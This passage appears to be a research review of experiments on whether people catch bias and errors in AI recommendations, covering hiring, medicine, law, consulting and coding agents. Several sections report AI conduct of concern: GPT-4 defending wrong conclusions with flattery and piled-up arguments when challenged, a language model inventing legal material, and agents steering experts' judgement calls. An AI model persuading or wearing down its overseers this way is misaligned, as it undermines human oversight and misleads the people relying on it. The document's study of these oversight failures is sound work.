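To test whether people correct a biased system, researchers can choose the system's bias, randomly assign who sees its recommendations, and compare the resulting choices. If people who see the recommendations choose differently from people who work alone, the recommendations caused the difference. The same data can show how far the final choices depart from the recommendations, which is mainly what an employer who has already decided to use a hiring agent needs to know. The same experiment can therefore show both that the recommendations biased people's choices and that people corrected some of the system's bias.

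### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment on correcting biased recommendations with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which applicant in each pair to hire or lend money to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

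The applicants were 528 members of the public whose performance the researchers had already measured. Each had done a five-minute job adding up sets of four numbers. Each had also received a loan of 100 points, which the researchers tripled, and could return any amount from zero to 300. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter conference paper on the experiment, describes how the researchers trained AI models on these results. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI used the same information except gender and nationality.

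Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded most of each applicant's characteristics separately and also gave an overall grade. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

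Participants made little use of the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two levels above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, when random choice would have given 50%. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. In a later questionnaire, the two groups rated their AI as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind it was. Participants who said they had relied on the AI had followed it no more than the others.

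Even this weak influence changed whom participants chose. Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. These preferences came from the HR professionals; the bankers showed neither. The fair AI removed the gender gap, while the generic AI shifted choices towards men and towards Germans.

The evidence for a shift against Italians is stronger than the evidence for a shift against women. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues describe a switch from discrimination against men to discrimination against women. In the longer report, that switch appears among male participants, with a weaker effect among female participants. The AI's nationality grades clearly influenced choices, while its gender grades had only a marginal influence.

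Participants who had said before making any choices that they preferred women or Italians chose more of them, and this link was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues also checked whether an unbiased AI might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely by giving them a reliable baseline to adjust. They found no sign of that, but the fair AI didn't reduce German participants' bias against Italians either.

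### Did the professionals correct the generic AI?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The Joint Research Centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), suggests that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Professionals with the generic AI made choices that were worse for Italians than the choices of professionals working alone. But they probably removed most of the bias that the generic AI would have shown if it had decided alone, because they followed its recommendations so rarely.

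Suppose the AI prefers the man in 90% of the pairs that contain a man and a woman, and people follow 55% of its recommendations regardless of what it recommends. The man then wins

$$0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 54\%$$

of these pairs. The AI's lean towards men was 40 points above an even split, and 4 points remain. In general, people who follow a share $f$ of recommendations without regard to their content keep a share $2f-1$ of the AI's bias, which is one tenth if $f$ is 0.55.

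The bankers also kept only about one tenth of the AI's advantage over choosing at random. Following the generic AI throughout would have got them back about 120 points per loan. Bankers who had the AI got back 110, and those without any AI got back 109, which was no better than choosing at random. Random choice would also have removed the AI's bias just as well as the bankers did. The bankers with the AI resembled an overseer with almost no sensitivity, who objects to nearly half of the recommendations whether they are good or bad.

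The 120 points probably overstate the AI's performance, since the researchers trained it on the same 528 applicants and did not test it on new ones. Nearly half the participants had worked in their field for more than five years, but this experience was of limited use because recruitment work doesn't teach the skill being tested, which was guessing how many sums a stranger can do in five minutes. Recruiters may well be more selective about which recommendations to reject when judging candidates for a job they know.

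### What the professionals said about overriding

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each, and seven of them came back for group workshops. These participants generally put their employer's perspective before their own view of fairness, and some were willing to accept a discriminatory recommendation if it suited the company's strategy. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI systems.

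This suggests that people may notice bias and choose not to correct it, which catch rates don't capture. A recruiter might see that an agent favours men but leave its list unchanged, believing the employer wants it that way. More training in spotting bias would not help this recruiter, but a clear instruction to correct it might. The participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also wanted to learn how their decisions had turned out. Such feedback is easier for a bank to provide, since it eventually finds out whether a customer has repaid.

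Several participants had a poor reason to distrust the AI. They thought that it only added up an applicant's characteristics, while they themselves could weigh the characteristics in combination. The model could in fact combine characteristics, but the display meant to help people judge it broke each prediction down into separate plus and minus grades. Gaudeul and colleagues admit that this display encouraged the mistake.

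The interviewees were volunteers, so their answers can suggest why people behaved as they did but not how common each reason was. In the workshops, participants recognised the situation from their work but objected to the choice and weighting of characteristics and to the format of the recommendations.

### Shortlists that copied the AI's bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found almost the opposite behaviour. Their 528 participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, rather than professionals. When asked about their experience of hiring or managing employees, participants most often answered "a small amount".

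In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. An earlier group of volunteers had rated these four about equally qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications and served mainly to disguise the study's purpose. Names and memberships of student or heritage societies signalled race. Half of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

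Participants first chose candidates without AI. They then worked through three scenarios in random order, with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias. For moderate bias, they used the rates at which three real language models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates. For severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. After excluding faulty trials, Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,526 scenarios.

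Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so every valid shortlist had either a white or a non-white majority. The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often participants chose a white majority.

| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Poorly paid jobs: AI | Poorly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
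| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, as in real models | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, matching stereotypes | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| Severe, reversed | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it in about 85 to 91% of shortlists. Everyone worked without AI first, so practice or tiredness might explain part of the change between that round and the later ones. But the neutral recommendations came in the same random order as the biased ones, and participants who saw them chose much as they had without AI.

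The 90% figure describes shortlists, not individual candidates. When the AI recommended both white men for a well-paid job, most people took both and added one other candidate. A white candidate then had about a 95% chance of an interview and an equally qualified non-white candidate about 55%, compared with 75% for each without AI. The ratio of the non-white candidate's chance to the white candidate's was 0.58, and it was about 0.71 under the moderate bias taken from real language models. Both ratios are below the 0.8 threshold in the earlier hiring example. Without AI, the ratio was almost exactly 1.

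The recommendations influenced even participants who thought poorly of them. Among those who called them unimportant, severe bias that matched racial stereotypes changed choices by 4% on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar stereotype more easily than an unfamiliar one. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but the same problem could plausibly arise with agents, whose biases may not resemble those a recruiter has learned to look for.

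The researchers also tried implicit association tests as a possible remedy. These tests measure how quickly people sort words or pictures when one key stands for two ideas, such as "white" and "high status". Employers already use them in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took one before screening CVs were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs than those who took it afterwards. With white and Asian candidates, the change appeared in poorly paid jobs instead, where preference for Asian candidates fell by a similar amount.

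The University of Washington, where most of the team worked, announced this as a 13% drop in bias, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Although the order of the tasks significantly affected how people treated the two kinds of job overall, no individual comparison reached significance. Wilson and colleagues also don't report that the test reduced the AI's influence on people's choices. The test seems to have moved people away from racial stereotypes whatever the AI recommended, which would have brought them closer to the AI's recommendations when its bias ran against the stereotype.

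### Why one group resisted and the other followed

People choosing at random would have agreed with the AI about half the time in either experiment, so chance agreement does not explain the gap between 55% and 90%. The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly what caused the gap, but some explanations fit the results better than others.

Gaudeul and colleagues warned the European professionals about bias in the generic AI, whereas Wilson and colleagues told their participants only that they were studying whether the AI's recommendations resembled people's and made decisions more efficient. The warning can't account for much of the professionals' reluctance to follow the generic AI, because they followed the fair AI just as rarely after hearing that relying on it would keep them from discriminating. However, any talk of discrimination may have made them wary of both AIs.

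Payment doesn't explain the difference well either. The European participants earned more for choosing good performers, while the Americans received a flat $8.65. A bonus gives people a reason to think for themselves, but most of the Europeans would have earned more by following the AI. They received no feedback, so they couldn't find this out.

The interface probably mattered more. Gaudeul and colleagues asked participants to state their preferences before they saw any AI recommendations, then displayed both in the same format. Participants therefore had a view of their own to defend, and they had only six facts about each applicant to compare. The American participants, by contrast, had four minutes to read five CVs and could follow a recommendation to finish in time.

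Participants also had little reason to disagree with the AI. When four candidates are equally qualified, someone who picks the two the AI recommends has not misjudged anyone's qualifications or passed over a better candidate. This may be the main reason participants copied the AI so closely. Real recruiters face a similar situation when hundreds of applicants meet the requirements and they can interview only twenty.

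### When following the AI makes people wrong

Equal candidates can't be the whole explanation, because people also follow biased systems when this leads them to wrong answers. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, reports a randomised experiment with clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states. HealthDay (2023) reported that the clinicians read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without AI as a baseline and six with an AI prediction, which some clinicians saw alongside an explanation.

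An ordinary AI with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased AI lowered accuracy to 11.3 points below the baseline, and explanations did not prevent the drop. The explanations should have made the bias easy to see because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that the AI was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

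These participants were experts doing a task they had trained for, and the task had a correct answer. They would have lost far more than 11 points if they had followed every bad prediction, so they must have rejected some of them or reached the right diagnosis despite them. Still, they did worse than they would have done alone, which is evidence against the idea that professional knowledge and an explanation are enough to protect people from a biased system. However, the explanations showed which parts of the input the AI relied on and did not address fairness between groups. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports better results for explanations that address fairness in a parole task.

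### Bias that enters through the reviewer

Older work on criminal justice shows that decisions can become biased even when the system doesn't use race. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people on the online platform Mechanical Turk to estimate how likely arrested defendants were to commit a crime or miss their court date if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants from a pool of 500 real cases. Participants in the control condition saw only a description of the defendant, including race. The others also saw a risk score from a model that used age, type of offence and criminal history, but not race.

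Since both groups judged the same defendants, Green and Chen could calculate how strongly the score influenced the estimates for each one:

$$I = \frac{t-c}{r-c},$$

where $c$ is the average estimate without the score, $t$ the average with it, and $r$ the score itself. If people alone put the risk at 30%, the score is 50% and people who see it answer 40%, the influence is 0.5. A value of 0 means that they ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

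When the score suggested a higher risk than people would otherwise have estimated, it raised their estimates 25.9% more for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score when the defendant was Black. The researchers paid them for accuracy, but their predictions were still less accurate than the score they saw. More confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the score's fairness were unrelated to its actual fairness.

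The participants were lay people, and Green and Chen caution that judges might behave differently. Their results still show that human review can widen a gap between groups when people accept unfavorable assessments of one group more readily than of another. An audit of only the hiring agent would not reveal this, so an employer would have to compare the agent's recommendations with the final decisions for each group.

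### Language models and real working conditions

Few experiments have tested whether professional reviewers catch a language model's bias between groups. Medical researchers have mostly tested the models without reviewers. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* found racial bias in the same direction in all ten model configurations it tested, and recommends bias audits and human oversight. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found that associations hidden in the models can lead to biased clinical decisions, and recommends that clinicians be "the ultimate safeguard". Neither recommendation is based on a test of whether clinicians notice the bias, and the results of Jabbour and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they would.

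*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a small randomised experiment in which 20 radiology residents received written cases of possible breast cancer with risk estimates from a language model. The experiment tested automation bias in general, not differences between groups of patients. More training appeared to protect the residents strongly against this bias, but an estimate from 20 people could change a lot in a larger study.

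The hiring, medical and criminal justice experiments are strong evidence that biased recommendations can cause biased or wrong decisions, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in real workplaces. Participants in the European study risked a few euros and would never meet the people they turned down. A recruiter who might have to defend a decision in court could be more careful, or could follow the AI more closely to help justify the decision. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the CV experiment, told the University of Washington that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible". Some researchers have obtained it, though, and *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a real platform made the AI's shortlists fairer by gender.

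Participants also judged only four to 25 cases, while the recruiter in the trainee scheme has 2,000. A recruiter reading that many files might notice a pattern, but would also have more time to grow tired or complacent. Everyone in these experiments worked alone, whereas in an organisation a technician can warn the recruiter that selection rates have diverged, a colleague can question a rejection, and an applicant can appeal.

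Finally, participants could look at the evidence themselves, because the researchers laid out the facts in full and the AI added a grade, a recommendation or a score. An agent that writes half-page summaries also selects the facts the recruiter sees first, and perhaps the only ones they read. If it leaves out a qualification more often for one group than for another, a recruiter who relies on the summaries could weigh every candidate impartially and still reproduce the bias.

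## Experiments on catching false output

Researchers can plant errors in AI output to measure how well people catch them. The comparison group determines what the result means. If that group sees the same errors from a human colleague, the experiment shows whether people treat AI differently. If it sees correct AI output, the experiment shows how much damage the errors do. If it works without AI, the experiment shows whether the AI helped. Most of the experiments make only one of these comparisons, and some make none.

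### Teachers and a wrong mark

The largest experiment, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise in their own subject, a list of which of the five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Four answers were correct in the harsh version, so the fair mark was 8, and only one was correct in the lenient version, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half that an AI grading system had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

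The main measure has a misleading name. The "grading fairness gap" is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one,

$$\text{gap} = |\text{teacher's mark} - \text{fair mark}|,$$

so a teacher who gives 6 to work worth 8 has a gap of 2. It does not compare girls with boys or any other social groups. A teacher who treated every pupil alike but couldn't add up would have a large gap.

| Suggested mark of 5 is | Gap if the teacher changes nothing | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark |
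|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 3 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 3 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left a larger error in place if the mark carried the AI label. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background; the unadjusted averages differ by 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but that estimate is imprecise and, on its own, does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a joint test of both versions, however, the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

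The label changed the result by at most a third of a point on a ten-point scale. The teachers' bigger failure was correcting too little of the error, and the label had little to do with that. Although they had the answers in front of them, on average they removed only about half of the error in the harsh version and less than 40% in the lenient one. Some may have had other reasons for leaving the rest, such as giving credit for effort. Since every teacher saw a suggested mark, the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion. Anyone could work out the fair mark by counting, so the experiment also tested willingness to override more than the ability to spot a mistake.

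Rigissa Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' ratings, given after they marked the work, only partly support this. They rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin when it was strict. On average they were also slightly unwilling to let AI grade pupils, but this scepticism did not make them correct its harsh marks.

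### Doctors reviewing drafts and treatment advice

In a simulation, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients failed, on average, to correct two thirds of the drafts with planted errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study, which Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics each received 18 patient messages with draft replies, and four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. Only one physician dealt with all four, yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

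At that rate, between two and three of the 18 replies would have reached patients with an error. The catch rate could be lower in ordinary practice, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and more than one in five drafts in the simulation was faulty. It could also be higher, since physicians often know their patients. The researchers judged the edits, so physicians may have noticed some of the "missed" errors and thought them harmless. Physicians also make mistakes in messages they write themselves, and the simulation had no group writing replies without AI, so it doesn't show whether patients would be safer without the drafts.

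In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly gave physicians trained in the use of AI either erroneous or error-free advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. Those given erroneous advice made less accurate diagnoses, so neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the model fully protected them. The comparison measures the harm from the errors, but not whether these physicians would have done better without AI.

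*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) can answer that question, with a more encouraging result. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the physician has to decide how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. The advice came from a model that compares a patient with similar earlier ones and ranks treatments by the predicted risk of death. Its errors are poor recommendations rather than invented facts, because it is not a language model. In the records of 6,928 patients, the model's choices were associated with better outcomes overall than the original doctors' choices, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

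The researchers then gave complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Five sepsis specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians working alone chose an optimal treatment in 47.1% of decisions. Those who saw a single recommended treatment did so in 56.3%, although following every recommendation would have given only 31.8%. Most of the difference between 31.8% and 56.3% reflects what the physicians could do without the advice. Their gain over working alone, about 9 percentage points, was not statistically significant. Still, the weak advice did not make their choices worse, whereas biased predictions made clinicians less accurate in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

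These figures also imply a minimum catch rate. The recommendation was less than optimal in 68.2% of decisions. Even if the physicians chose well every time the recommendation was optimal, that accounts for only 31.8 of the 56.3 points. The other 24.5 must come from decisions in which they replaced a poor recommendation with an optimal treatment, so they put right at least

$$\frac{24.5}{68.2} \approx 36\%$$

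of the poor recommendations.

Physicians dealt with poor recommendations largely by adjusting them. They often moved to a neighbouring treatment, such as the same medication with somewhat more fluid, and these treatments were optimal far more often than those further from the recommendation. Physicians were not especially good at recognising bad advice. A recommendation made them more likely to choose exactly the treatment it named, and this effect was not significantly weaker when the advice was poor.

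Other physicians saw either a list of treatments to consider or a list of treatments to avoid, which the researchers had hoped would encourage independent thinking. Neither group did significantly better than physicians working alone. Physicians who saw the treatments to avoid chose an optimal treatment in 42.9% of decisions, significantly less often than those who saw the single recommendation. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and most of them had seen the single recommendation. This may partly explain the difference, but seven comments are limited evidence.

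### False material in legal work

A physician can improve a roughly correct dose recommendation with a small adjustment, but if a language model invents a court decision, the lawyer has to notice it and remove it.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that counted hallucinations in finished legal work. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 law students from two American universities each completed six tasks, such as writing an email to a client or analysing a complaint. They did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent, a tool that retrieves legal sources for a language model to use in its answer. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from Clio, the company that sells Vincent, gives the number of students as 137 for the published version.

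AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that work done with Vincent contained hallucinations at about the same rate as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. Minnesota Law, one of the law schools involved in the study, says in *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* that Vincent reduced the number of hallucinations, but the study's abstract says only that it "avoids introducing more hallucinations".

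The same students used both tools, with the tool for each task assigned at random, so the difference is unlikely to be due to one tool having more careful reviewers. Students using o1-preview could have removed all the invented material but did not. The trial doesn't give a catch rate, because it counted only the hallucinations left in the finished work, not those the students had already deleted. The participants also weren't qualified lawyers, who might check citations more strictly because a false one can lose them a case or get them fined.

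The tools also raised productivity by 50 to 130% in five of the six tasks. A lawyer who finishes a memo in half the time could look up every citation and still save time. However, the o1-preview results suggest that the students spent too little of the saved time on such checks.

### Arguing with the model

A reviewer who suspects an error may ask the model about it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports on 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and their co-authors analysed the conversations, which contained 4,339 prompts.

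When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4's reply typically defended it with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, the replies contained apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges produced a wider mix of arguments, including appeals to the model's credibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgement.

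Many people would check an answer by asking the model to justify it. If the model responds with a better-written defence of the same mistake, the reviewer may become more confident without being better informed. Randazzo told Walsh that users end up persuaded or worn down. However, Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in, and the conversation records alone can't show that the model's rhetoric changed a consultant's decision. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may respond differently when challenged.

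An experiment with students gives an idea of how often people give in to a language model's arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked the students 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of the questions with a model that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it.

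| | Model always argues for the wrong answer | Model always argues for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learn the correct answer after each conversation | followed 21% of the time | followed 67% of the time |
| Participants never learn the correct answer | followed 48% of the time | followed 38% of the time |

Without feedback, participants did not learn to distrust a model that misled them every time. They were also easier to persuade in a conversation than with a short written hint. The questions were deliberately hard, and students in a pre-test got 47% of them right, about what they would have scored by guessing between the two options. Consultants and lawyers should know more about their own fields, but they, too, often get no feedback on whether the answers they accepted were right.

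### When there is no error to catch

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that agents do the coding and calculations while experts make the decisions that matter. To test it, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to work with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. The analysts had to estimate whether an advisory programme had raised productivity at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it.

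The analysts had to make four decisions that each had two defensible answers, such as whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour in each decision, and another determined its position on the final recommendation. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for its side, and the analysts did not know that its side had been assigned.

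In the four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, so the coin flip moved the chance that an analyst would pick a given option from about 14% to about 86%. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that analysts who had already taken the opposite side when the agent disagreed switched 60% of the time. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But the agent's positions on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

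Neither answer was wrong, as with the equally qualified candidates in the CV experiment, so the 86% does not measure the catch rate. The results are more of a problem for an organisation that treats the analyst's signature as a sign of independent judgement. When explaining their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

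Having a second analyst sign off might not help much either. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Two analysts who each used the agent could therefore agree mainly because they got the same advice.

The agent also seems to have prevented many ordinary mistakes. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. An employer could reasonably accept the agent's influence on judgement calls in exchange for fewer serious flaws, provided it knows that it is making this trade. The trial used one task with artificial data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. People who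 knew the subject might have resisted the agent's influence more often.

### Invented facts, bad reasoning and omissions

The experiments measured different things, so their figures show only roughly how well reviewers cope with different kinds of error.

| Study | What was wrong | What would expose it | How much reviewers put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | A mark that contradicts the list of correct answers | Counting | 36–54% of the average error |
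| Biro and colleagues | Factual errors and omissions in messages to patients | Medical knowledge, the patient's message | About 33% of faulty drafts |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | Poor treatment recommendations | Clinical judgement | At least 36% of poor recommendations |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Invented legal material | Looking up the source | Unknown, but some remained |

An invented fact should be the easiest kind of false output to catch, because a reviewer can look it up and get a clear answer. When reviewers miss one, it is usually because checking takes time and nothing in the text shows that a check is needed. A fabricated citation has the same format as a real one, so a reviewer who checks only what looks suspicious will probably miss it.

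Catching bad reasoning takes more skill. The facts in a treatment plan may all be correct, so the physician has to work out independently what the patient needs before seeing that the conclusion is wrong. An expert who does this can find a better answer without identifying the faulty step, as many of the sepsis physicians apparently did.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because the text contains no false sentence to check. If a reply to a patient doesn't mention that a symptom needs urgent attention, the physician has to think of the warning unprompted. The analysts in the Anthropic trial faced a milder version of this problem. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", and according to KIberblick the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither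 took a position of their own nor asked about alternatives.

There is little direct evidence for this ranking. In the experiment on patient messages, epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors in each of the four faulty drafts, so the drafts were about equally hard to correct. But four drafts are too few to compare types of error. A proper test would plant many invented facts, faulty inferences and omissions of similar importance in the same set of documents, and count the corrections for each type.

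Omissions also take longer to check. The recruiter in the trainee scheme has to read the whole CV to find what the agent's summary left out, and then the summary saves very little time.

### Does expertise raise the catch rate?

In the Greek experiment, better-qualified teachers showed no sign of being less willing to accept an AI's mistakes. Teachers with a master's degree or doctorate left significantly more of the harsh error in place under the AI label than under the colleague label, as did teachers under 51 and those who felt confident with technology. The label made no significant difference among teachers who had only a bachelor's degree, were older or felt less confident. Years of teaching experience did not change the label's effect.

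The differences between these subgroups are uncertain and concern only the additional error under the AI label, so highly educated teachers could still have marked more accurately overall. 凤凰网 reports that research experience, education and self-rated expertise also did not reliably reduce the agent's influence in the Anthropic trial. However, the trial had only 50 analysts and could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

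The psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues asked doctors to judge how well a treatment worked in patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it, DHInsights reports. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it, and the doctors did not notice. Their results closely resembled those of lay people in an earlier study. Medical training may have helped little because noticing the error required comparing two recovery rates, which is more a statistical skill than a clinical one.

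Very skilled people may even be more likely to do worse with an AI's help. An article in The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. If the researchers chose the six by their scores without the aid, chance would explain part of the drop, because people with exceptionally good results usually do a little worse the next time. The same article reports that manipulated listing prices influenced estate agents as strongly as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

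Experts do not always defer to AI, though. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence. If the AI and the radiologist have looked at the same image, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because a misleading shadow could lead both to the same error. An expert can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still be too reassured when it agrees.

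The most favourable evidence for expertise comes from records of ordinary use. Anthropic analysed Claude Code use and found that people who know the subject of their task succeed more often and recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Coding skill did not have the same effect. This fits the idea that subject knowledge is what helps, but users choose their own tasks, and experts may give the agent clearer instructions.

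Such knowledge probably helps most when it gives the reviewer a firm answer before the AI provides one. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the model was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only if participants were already very confident in their own answer. In the Anthropic trial, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of decisions, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. Analysts who had already committed to the opposite position gave way 60% of the time, compared with 86% overall.

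## Experiments on supervising agents through multi-step tasks

A person overseeing an agent through a multi-step task can approve its plan, approve individual actions, stop it while it runs, or read the record afterwards. Researchers have tested all four methods since 2025, mostly in small studies of programmers, technology workers and lay people. The only specialists who checked an agent's work in their own field were the programmers and eight machine-learning researchers. None of the experiments measured whether overseers notice bias between groups.

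### Code that passes the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to supervise a coding agent through six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed an automatic check, with a comment describing the problem. In the other two, the code contained a "silent defect", a deliberately planted error that the check didn't detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee correct code. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before handing the work over.

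Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up customers' charges and subtract their refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 people fixed this defect, but only one of 12 fixed another that wrongly merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. The average catch rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

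Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each person's checking got:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked only in general ways, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

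In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never tested anything specific to the task. Most of these people had done some extra checking, so they would have looked diligent in an activity log. A recruiter does much the same kind of checking by rereading an agent's summary and asking the agent whether it is sure. Repeating the search of the professional register might reveal the error.

People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of the difference is the time it took to repair the code, so people would not necessarily have found the other defects if they had spent five more minutes.

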